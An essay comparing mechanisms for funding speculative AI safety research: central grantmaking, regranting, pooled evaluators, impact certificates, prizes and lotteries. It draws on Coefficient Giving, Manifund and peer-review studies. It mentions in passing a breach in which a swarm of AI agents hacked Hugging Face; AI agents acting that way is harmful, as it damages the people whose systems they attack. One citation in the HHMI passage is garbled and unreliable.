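# Regranting, impact certificates and prizes as ways to fund speculative AI safety research

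## Why speculative safety research is hard to fund

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways nobody intended. AI companies do some of this research, and a few governments run AI safety institutes, but much of the independent work depends on donations. Funders have tried five main ways of choosing what to fund.

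In central grantmaking, one foundation's staff or committee chooses which projects to fund from its budget before the work starts. Regranting gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget of a donor's money to grant at their own discretion. With pooled evaluators, several people score the same applications, and funders decide how much weight to give each person's scores. Retroactive funding pays for work already done, at a price that depends on how valuable the work turned out to be. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to any retroactive funding a project later receives. An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for meeting a stated goal or submitting the best entry.

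The choice of funding method may not matter much for ordinary projects, but it matters for speculative research, where nobody can put a confident probability on success or even describe beforehand what success would look like. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute did not exist yet, so there were no results to inspect. If its members start on a new theory of, say, when an AI system will accept correction, it may take years to learn whether the theory is valuable, and only a handful of people could judge it in the meantime.

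The other grant gives Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years. Epoch will spend part of the money on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. After a year, a funder can check whether the tasks exist, whether the scores are reliable and whether anyone uses them, even if people still disagree about how much good the benchmarks did.

A benchmark may also find a paying customer. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A published theory is free for everyone to use, so no single user has much reason to pay for it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he sees a large role for philanthropy in paying for such public goods before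 governments are ready to regulate.

### Hits, duds and what each one costs

Funders accept long odds because they expect a few projects to produce most of the total value, a pattern called heavy-tailed returns. The stock market is a well-measured example. *Most donors get risk wrong*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 US common stocks since 1926. The most common lifetime outcome for a stock was a complete loss, and 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small safety funder, compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed.

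Suppose that twenty researchers each ask for $100,000. Nineteen of the projects will come to nothing, one will produce something worth $10 million to the donor, and nobody can tell which. Funding all twenty costs $2 million and leaves the donor $8 million ahead. Now consider the two mistakes a funder can make. Paying for a dud wastes $100,000. Missing the hit forfeits $10 million less the $100,000 it would have cost, or $9.9 million, as much as ninety-nine duds waste. In general a grant is a good bet when

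p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a success and C the cost. With these numbers the threshold is 1%, so a project that will fail ninety-eight times in a hundred is still worth backing.

Selective funding can also lose value. Suppose a committee receives twenty applications for $100,000 each, and one of the projects would produce $10 million of value. Rejecting the ten applications it likes least saves $1 million. If there is more than a 10% chance that the valuable project is among those ten, the expected loss exceeds the saving, and the committee would do better to fund all twenty. Rejecting ten at random would make that chance 50%, so the committee has to be much better than chance at recognising good unproven ideas, and that skill is scarce.

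All twenty grants were sound given what anyone knew before the work (ex ante), but nineteen were wasted judging by what happened (ex post). A donor who reviews grants one at a time and ex post will see mostly failure, so staff who expect such a review have a reason to prefer the benchmark to the theory.

The example leaves out what other funders would have done and the harm that projects can cause. A grant's counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If there was an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for the winning project, that project counts for only $2 million and the twenty grants just break even (ignoring whatever good the other funder does with the money it saved). A famous researcher with three funding offers may be more likely to succeed than an unknown one with none, but a fourth offer may change nothing. Some safety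 projects could also make matters worse, for instance by teaching developers how to build more dangerous systems. If one of the nineteen failed projects did $10 million of damage, the twenty grants would produce a net loss of $2 million.

It is hard to know how heavy the tail is in AI safety research, because research has no share price. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI "have aged really well". The example in the interview is Redwood Research, a lab that Coefficient helped to start. OpenAI called in Redwood to analyse a breach in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face. Berger said that infrastructure of that kind would clearly not exist without philanthropy. His claim is plausible, but he heads the organisation that paid, and the claim concerns a success that people picked out afterwards.

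### Three questions for every mechanism

Funding methods differ in who decides, when the money arrives and who bears the loss if the work fails. One committee member can talk the others out of funding a project that would have succeeded, while a regrantor needs nobody's agreement. A funder who pays first has to predict the results. One who pays afterwards can look at them, but the researcher needs something to live on in the meantime. A foundation can spread the loss from nineteen failed projects over a large budget, whereas a graduate student cannot absorb the loss from even one.

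| Mechanism | Who decides | When the money arrives | Who bears the loss if the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central grantmaking | Staff or committee of one foundation | Before the work | The donor |
| Regranting | One regrantor | Before the work | The donor |
| Pooled evaluators | Several evaluators, whose scores the funders weight | Before the work | The funders |
| Retroactive funding and impact certificates | The retroactive funder; investors too, if they buy certificates early | After the work, or earlier from investors | The researcher, or the investors who bought in |
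| Inducement prize | Judges who apply rules set in advance | After the work | The entrants, including good ones who do not win |

The funding methods in the first three rows differ only in who decides what to fund. Those in the last two move the risk from the donor to someone else, who has to be willing to take it.

### Who pays, and how much

The most complete public list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals and regranting. The list covers thirteen funders and was last updated on 1 November. Many of its figures are best guesses, and most of those for 2026 are forecasts, so the last column of the table shows what each figure is based on.

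| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | An aim in hiring pages it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
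| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Expected payout of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communications to Manifund |
| Five smaller funders together | About $17M | About $53M | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are slightly too high because some money passes through two of the listed funders and is counted twice. Coefficient's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but the 2026 share would be about 62% without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. That figure is among the least certain in the table. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published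 a list of them.

Coefficient Giving puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's total for 2025 is higher than Coefficient's. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly.

The field looks even narrower when counted by donors instead of organisations. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected Good Ventures to supply about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. Moskovitz is also contributing $29 million to SFF's main round, alongside $34 million from SFF's founding donor, Jaan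 Tallinn, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can therefore have different people judge the proposal at SFF or Lightcone, but some of the money there still comes from Moskovitz. Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, Transformer reports, and has urged other funders to correct its blind spots.

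The five mechanisms are just as unequal in size. Staff at foundations and advisory groups allocate most of the money on Manifund's list. SFF and Lightcone Commons, the two that pool evaluators, account for about 6% of the 2026 total. Manifund's own platform accounts for less than half of 1%, although SFF also lets around forty people approve fast grants from individual budgets. There is very little retroactive funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September. SFF has announced an inducement prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting safety inspections between leading AI companies. The evidence on the less common mechanisms comes from small sums and may not apply to large ones.

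### The money that AI companies may add

These totals could soon look small beside the charitable promises attached to stock in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the promises, which the news site TechCrunch estimated at $156 billion when the shares stood near $95. Roughly $80 billion of this is a fund to which the company gave 5% of its shares, about $23 billion is stock that employees have pledged, and about $53 billion is the company's match for those pledges. The total changes by about $1.6 billion for every dollar change in the share price, so at the offer price it would be $136 billion.

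The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values these pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. TechCrunch's estimate excludes them, and Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

A tax filing valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which the Foundation gave away about $41 million across all causes, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its giving has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the Foundation committed $1 billion in grants in eight months and has already paid out several hundred million dollars. There seems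 to be no comparable public estimate of what OpenAI's staff and founders will give personally.

The most widely quoted forecast for the whole wave, from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), is about $370 billion of new philanthropic assets, or $37 billion a year if donors spend a tenth annually. It was made in May, before Anthropic's shares had a public price, and covers all causes, including malaria and animal welfare. If one twentieth of the yearly sum went to AI safety, that would match the total on Manifund's list for 2026, but whether that much will is guesswork. Berger, whose organisation expects to advise some of these donors, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring.

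The money also won't come immediately. Most Anthropic staff cannot sell the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late 2027. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* predicts that the first large sums will reach donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors to give later, in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Until donors sell, the amount they can give depends on the value of the companies that much safety research is supposed to scrutinise. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) thinks nobody has accounted for this dependence.

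### More money than judges

Grantmakers still have to choose the projects, and there are few of them. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they divided $1.85 billion evenly, each would be responsible for between $31 million and $62 million. Muehlhauser tells applicants for grantmaking jobs at Coefficient that they would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and that when the organisation hires one fewer person, the money they would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

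A reader who has served as an SFF evaluator doubted this. The reader named five well-known safety organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF moves millions of dollars on the advice of people it hires part-time for a month or two. The reader argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave general reasons why an organisation that Coefficient thinks well of can still be short of money. It may be looking for other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient, its use of extra money may not meet Coefficient's bar, or Coefficient's staff may not have had time to consider it. He added that much of the new staff's time would go into finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

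The point about the queue partly supports the reader's case, since a quick decision by a part-timer might well be better than a year's wait. But Muehlhauser also knew of private information that counted against some of SFF's grantees, and he doubted that evaluators with more time would have chosen them. Neither Muehlhauser nor the reader offered any record of how the quick and slow grants had turned out.

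## Central grantmaking: the standard of comparison

Advocates of regranting, prizes and impact certificates usually argue that these methods would fix a fault in central grantmaking, which they say is slow, overlooks outsiders or avoids risk. Whether the alternatives are worth having depends on how central grantmaking works and what it does well. Coefficient Giving is the obvious case to examine, because it supplies more than half of the field's money and has published its procedure.

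### From a first conversation to a payment

Most Coefficient grants start when an employee, the grant investigator, notices a person or organisation that might deserve money and arranges a conversation, rather than when someone applies. If the idea still looks good, the investigator often writes a short note for senior colleagues, so that nobody spends weeks on a proposal those colleagues would reject. The investigation that follows typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The investigator asks what the applicant plans to do, why it would matter, what might go wrong and how the applicant would use larger or smaller sums. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or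 two.

Legally, their approval is only a recommendation. Coefficient passes it to a partner that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures foundation, which does its own checks before paying. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage are made. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and American non-profits and 76 days for universities abroad. Afterwards the investigator asks for updates, often every six months, but by default Coefficient does not require formal written reports. Renewing a grant usually requires another investigation, which looks at progress since the last one.

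Coefficient designed the process to rely heavily on the investigator's judgement. In Coefficient's early years, Helen Toner argued in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a grant can rest on more sophisticated reasoning when fewer people have to understand the case for it. Under a 2017 rule, senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could give away the last 10% without meeting either test, subject to basic checks. Some senior staff still have a small discretionary pool.

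The process has since become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. This makes a Coefficient investigator's role more like a regrantor's, though the investigator usually still has to persuade one colleague.

Coefficient also runs open calls occasionally. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million, with most grants expected to range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a response within two weeks and a final decision in roughly two months. The call listed 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for proposals in three of the areas and encouraged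 applicants with other options to avoid them. Two of the three were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people.

A funder has good reason to be wary of such proposals, since a weak plan for a grand new theory is easy to write and hard to tell from a strong one. But the same call described it as an important possibility that none of the existing approaches would be sufficient. The most speculative applicants faced the highest bar, and the list was based on what the judges already understood.

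### What full-time staff can do

Grantmakers do more than choose between finished proposals. Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, describes asking applicants to expand one strand of work and shrink another, to hire for a role they had not considered, or to accept milestones as a condition of receiving the second half of the money. Grantmakers also think up organisations that ought to exist and look for people to found them. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. A mechanism that only scores applications cannot do any of this.

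Full-time staff can also take references and hear things that nobody would write on a public forum, such as that a founder's last team fell apart or that a celebrated result did not replicate. But outsiders cannot check decisions based on this kind of information, and Hazell writes that many of the best successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe.

One that he can describe is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was some students' side project. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. So a large foundation can spot a tiny, unproven project. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody has published a list of similar grants that failed.

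Size is the other advantage, and the clearest example is Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work. Under the terms in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it gets a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The whole process took six weeks. Part of the base is a small budget for regranting to researchers elsewhere. (The research group Timaeus has merged with Resolution.)

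No other mechanism has put a comparable sum into one safety project. Manifund reports that SFF's entire main round for 2026 came to less than half as much, spread across 115 grants. The British government's Alignment Project, another centrally run programme, had £27 million in total funding when it announced its first grantees in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An organisation that wants to hire a large team and rent a lot of computing power can hardly plan around dozens of small grants that may not arrive.

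The same size concentrates the risk, because Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now and a handful of people made the decision. It will also be hard to judge whether they were right. Resolution promises either faster progress on alignment or evidence of why the problem is hard. Both would be useful, but few outcomes would clearly count as failure, and some of the people best able to judge may by then be working at Resolution.

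### Too few grantmakers, or too few projects?

Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical safety grants team at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held its work back too much and that technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

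Those two observations may have a common cause. A researcher rarely prepares a budget, a team and a two-year plan for a funder who isn't answering, so a shortage of staff can later show up as a shortage of proposals. This fits Hazell's experience in AI governance, where he regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay plausibly good applications because nobody had time to evaluate them. Neither he nor Favaloro gives a count, and there is no record of the projects that nobody proposed.

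More staff may not help people the staff don't know. Hazell reports that Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance partly to free staff to seek out projects themselves. According to Manifund's list, none of the five largest funders had an open call for technical research projects on 1 November 2026. Coefficient was inviting applications from founders of new organisations and people who run training and events. The OpenAI Foundation had no application route for safety work, Longview had no open call, Astralis did not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic ignored most of those it got. Someone with an unusual idea and no contacts would have had to try a smaller funder.

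Rejected applicants also have trouble finding out why they were turned down. In 2025 the head of an AI policy group complained that several of the main funders had rejected it and that none of them scored applications against published criteria. The applicant had earlier run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a charity could look up how many points its results would earn. Without a rubric, the applicant argued, even the funder cannot tell whether a decision was based on its aims or on a grantmaker's tastes.

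The applicant had an obvious grievance, but Toner's account supports the factual part of the complaint: she wrote that Open Philanthropy expected to rely on informed judgement instead of formal requirements. That is defensible for speculative research, because points tend to go to things one can count, such as past papers and promised outputs, and a new theory has few of those. The applicant also wanted grantmakers to be free to overrule the score if they explained why. Explaining would take little effort and would at least leave a record to compare with how the grants turned out.

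### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, one natural place to apply with an odd idea was the Long-Term Future Fund, a committee of mostly part-time managers hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, the centre's grantmaking arm, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Grants from Coefficient's main AI fund averaged $1.7 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking has also slowed sharply, from 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 to only 20 in 2025, by Manifund's count.

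The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead explains that other funders now make many small safety grants and that the managers had found more valuable uses for their time. The fund also faced a legal difficulty. Many of the grants that most excited the lead went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics, and these took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the host charity to risk. Over time the lead had begun to consider only what the host could comfortably handle, which shows how a fund can become less willing to support unusual projects without anyone voting against them.

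The lead also disputes the case for full-time staff, arguing that the main shortage is of people who notice important things others have missed, and that spending the whole working week on applications is a poor way to develop that ability. The fund therefore relied on managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. Hazell, who wants more people to become full-time grantmakers, concedes that the job leaves little room for depth. But part-time managers have to fit grantmaking around their other work, and a fund that makes 20 grants in a year does little for several hundred applicants, even if its managers have thought deeply about the field.

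About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Another $0.9 million or so is seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that whether a pilot happens often depends on its first $25,000. As of November, the public database listed no grants from the new fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that its evaluation of the old fund does not carry over to the new one, because the team and scope have changed. The outgoing lead agrees that the record belongs mostly to the people who made the decisions, so a donor who trusts a foundation is relying on its current staff.

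### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

There seem to be no controlled trials of AI safety grantmakers, so the best evidence comes from other sciences, above all medicine. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run as part of a grant competition at an American medical school. The researchers randomly assigned each of 142 evaluators 15 of the 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. The evaluators knew neither the authors nor one another. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but highly novel proposals scored lower.

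Evaluators were also harsher on work close to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the penalty for high novelty was similar. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that experts see more of the flaws in familiar work and misread work that departs from it. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they concede that very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

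Later results do not settle that. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) looks at education research funded by the US National Science Foundation and finds only weak, inconsistent links between a project's novelty and how its researchers fared afterwards. In some divisions, the most novel projects had slightly fewer citations in the short term, but that could be because good new ideas take longer to catch on.

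The evidence on what foundations choose to fund is a little clearer. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) examines applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and finds no statistical link between novelty and success. Applicants with more citations and more past grants did better. Promotional language in a proposal also mattered, while its length, readability and concreteness made little or no difference.

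These effects probably run in the same direction in AI safety, though their size may differ. In a small field, nearly everyone qualified to judge a theory works close to it, so harsh scores are likely, and adding more experts does not cancel a bias they share. However, a Coefficient investigator knows who the applicant is and can call to ask about anything unclear, which should reduce misreading, though perhaps not the influence of the investigator's taste.

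### Do better scores mean better research?

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews several studies in which proposals with better scores had more impact. One study, by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, covers 137,215 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels rank proposals from 0, the best, to 100. Among projects whose leaders had similar records, those ranked about ten points worse had 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer highly cited papers. Reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. They were also better at predicting hits than at predicting the number of publications, which is encouraging if hits produce most of the value.

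Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 projects with percentile scores of 20 or better because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Among these projects, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH could fund only half of them and chose by score, a project in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the projects with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

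Both results can be true because scientific output is very uneven. NIH projects in Li and Agha's data received a mean of 291 citations but a median of 116. Projects with better scores can therefore receive noticeably more citations on average, even though the scores barely help predict which of two good proposals will turn out better. A funder who takes this seriously would read proposals carefully enough to remove the weak ones and then stop, because spending months ranking the rest would gain very little.

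Neither analysis includes rejected proposals, so neither can show whether the NIH turned away better work than it funded. The NIH is probably a favourable case for reviewers because it has about 200 specialist panels and decades of citation data. AI safety has a few dozen grantmakers, who can check their judgement against little more than retrospective scores of past grants. If experts can barely rank good proposals in cell biology, there is little reason to expect a small foundation to rank them in a field that hasn't agreed on its basic questions.

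### Paying people for longer

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The third was an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers liked the first two but urged him to drop the third because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended if the results had come too late.

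*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story to ask whether funders could make such gambles less risky for scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects. It supports them for five years, usually renews at least once, reviews them leniently the first time and gives those it drops two more years of funding. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project. The study compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *make better science less limits longer time*, 2009) with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

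The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks. But HHMI did not pick its scientists at random, and it gave them prestige and resources as well as time. Azoulay and colleagues could only partly adjust for this.

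AI safety funders can copy HHMI's tolerance for early failure more easily than the rest of its model. HHMI chose scientists who had already proved themselves, and AI safety, as a young field, has few of them. HHMI's investigators also had about a decade, while Coefficient is planning partly for the chance that AI transforms the world within a few years. Most projects in the 2025 open call were expected to last between six months and two years, and the recent renewals for Redwood Research and Epoch AI run for two and three years respectively. Resolution's grant is closer to the HHMI model in one respect, because the extra $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, so Resolution could still receive it if a line of research failed.

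### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise sound proposals but cannot rank them, a funder could screen out the bad ones and choose among the rest by lottery, as Fang and colleagues suggest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that already do this, including the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council. Most set a minimum standard and give every proposal above it the same chance. Supporters hope this will save reviewers' time, curb favouritism and encourage riskier research.

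In the simple version, a proposal can lose to a clearly worse one because both cleared the bar. Small changes in scores can also affect the chance of funding far too much. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example in which two proposals each have a 50% chance of getting the last award. If a third proposal's score rises slightly, it enters the draw, and all three then have a one-in-three chance. The paper proposes making the chance of funding rise gradually with the score.

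These are improvements to the draw and do not show that lotteries lead to better research. If reviewers underrate very novel proposals, as Boudreau and colleagues found, many of those will also fail the initial screening and never enter the draw.

A lottery makes more sense for grants of a few thousand dollars than for distributing $160 million, because careful review of a small grant can cost nearly as much as the grant. A safety funder would still have to exclude projects that might do harm. By Manifund's count, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, almost all in 2026. If it chose at random among the applications it judged sound, those not chosen would form a fair comparison group, and following both groups would give a direct estimate of how much difference the grants made. With heavy-tailed returns, one lucky project could dominate the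 comparison, so the funder would need to run the lottery for several years.

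## Regranting: budgets given to individuals

A regrantor can give away a donor's money without persuading a colleague, unlike a grant investigator at Coefficient Giving. An intermediary organisation does the paperwork. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the method in 2022, and Manifund has run a similar AI safety programme every year since 2023. Manifund publishes its regrants along with the regrantors' reasons, so outsiders can study them far more closely than most foundations' grants. But Manifund also wrote most of the assessments of those grants, often while raising money for the next round.

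### One grant from start to finish

In May 2023 an anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls D, offered about $1.5 million for a year of regranting. D chose five well-known people to give it away, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund added eleven regrantors of its own with about $50,000 each, funded mostly by a grant from SFF.

That summer Jesse Hoogland asked for funding on Manifund's public site so that he and three colleagues could spend six months testing an approach called developmental interpretability. Interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal workings to explain how it arrives at its answers. Hoogland's group wanted to study how those workings form during training, and suspected that they form in abrupt steps. The team promised evidence on whether the approach was viable. Required to discuss possible harms, they conceded that the work could speed up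 AI development, declined to describe how, and rated the risk over the next year as quite low. They had no other funding yet but had applied to two other funders, SFF and Lightspeed.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic and one of D's five regrantors, put in $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and his published reasons included his belief that the team was "quite capable of tackling this problem". Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* records that Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's website, had offered to add 10% to another regrantor's money. Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd also contributed, and the total reached $143,200.

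Manifold for Charity, the registered non-profit behind the platform, does its legal check after the regrantor has decided to fund a project. Its *Process for selecting grantees* requires recipients to sign an agreement to spend the money on charitable purposes and stay out of election campaigns. In almost all cases, they also agree not to lobby. Staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission, but leave the regrantor to judge the quality of the research. Once staff approve the grant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. By the 2025 programme, money could reach a recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation (Manifund, 2025).

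Other donors and regrantors can add money to a project on the site, and a recipient can post a new request when the first grant runs out. Hoogland's team, which became the research group Timaeus that October, later posted a new request.

Regrantors risk only their time and reputation, and in 2023 they were unpaid volunteers, but reputation seems to have mattered. Joel Becker, one of the eleven regrantors Manifund chose, writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he examined his reasons more carefully than when he gave away his own money, mainly because he felt responsible for whether projects happened and did not want to look foolish in front of his peers.

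### What one person can know

Regranting is supposed to make use of private knowledge. A donor can easily find out that Hubinger is a respected researcher, but not which of the people he has mentored deserves $100,000. Richardson (2025) argues in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that giving Hubinger the budget lets him act on what he knows. A regrantor can also offer money to someone who hasn't asked for any.

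Becker's experience supports only part of this. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage, but of his eight grants, one came from asking that network for recommendations and one from something he already knew privately. He isn't sure why. Possible reasons are that he had met few people in person that year and that the people he asked didn't usually look for new projects. His $50,000 budget was also too small to act on the tips he most wanted, such as that a particular person should start a particular organisation.

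Hoogland's proposal came through an open call that anyone could read, so Hubinger's private knowledge helped him judge the project but not find it. Becker's most distinctive contribution was getting people to ask for money. He writes that three of his eight grantees did so only because of him, so a fund that waits for applications would never have heard from them.

Manifund (2026) also argues from diminishing returns that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Suppose a professional has $30 million to give and funds the most promising projects first. The first $100,000 might produce ten times its cost in value, but the last $100,000 should produce only slightly more than its cost, because a sensible funder keeps going until the next grant is barely worth making. A newcomer who knows of one project worth twice its cost would then do more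 good with $100,000 than the professional would with their last $100,000, despite being much worse at the job overall.

The argument holds only if the newcomer funds a project that the professional would have missed, and it covers only the newcomer's first few grants. Becker expects returns to fall faster within one regrantor's budget than at a central fund, because one person comes across fewer projects. He adds that this makes a regrantor's early grants look unusually strong. But if Muehlhauser is right that Coefficient usually holds money for another year when it lacks the staff to grant it, a regrantor may only have to do better than Coefficient would by granting the same money later.

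If Becker is right about individual budgets, a donor who wants to expand regranting should recruit more regrantors instead of increasing existing budgets, though recruiting more also has a drawback.

### When any one of thirteen can say yes

Thirteen regrantors gave away money in Manifund's 2025 cycle. Imagine a project that would do harm, and suppose that each of the thirteen has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to back it. The project needs only one of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one says yes is

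1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

If thirteen regrantors judge a harmful project independently, and each is right nineteen times out of twenty, the chance that at least one of them funds it is still about half. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If the same thirteen people formed a committee that needed seven votes, they would fund the project about once in a million times. Manifund would like around 35 regrantors if it can raise $5 million for 2026, and with that many acting alone, the chance that at least one funds the project would be 83%.

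Those figures are too extreme, because real regrantors don't make independent mistakes. They read one another's comments and know many of the same people. If all thirteen always agreed, the risk would be 5%, and a committee of the same people would do no better. The risk is also lower for the many projects that only two or three regrantors notice. If each regrantor had to convince one independent colleague, who was also wrong 5% of the time, the risk would fall from 49% to about 3%.

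By the same arithmetic, individual regrantors are more likely than a committee to fund good ideas that most experts would dismiss. If each regrantor has only a 5% chance of recognising a brilliant project, it has a 49% chance of getting funded by at least one of them and practically no chance with the committee. Letting regrantors decide alone therefore makes sense when the worst outcome is a wasted budget, but much less sense when a project could do lasting damage.

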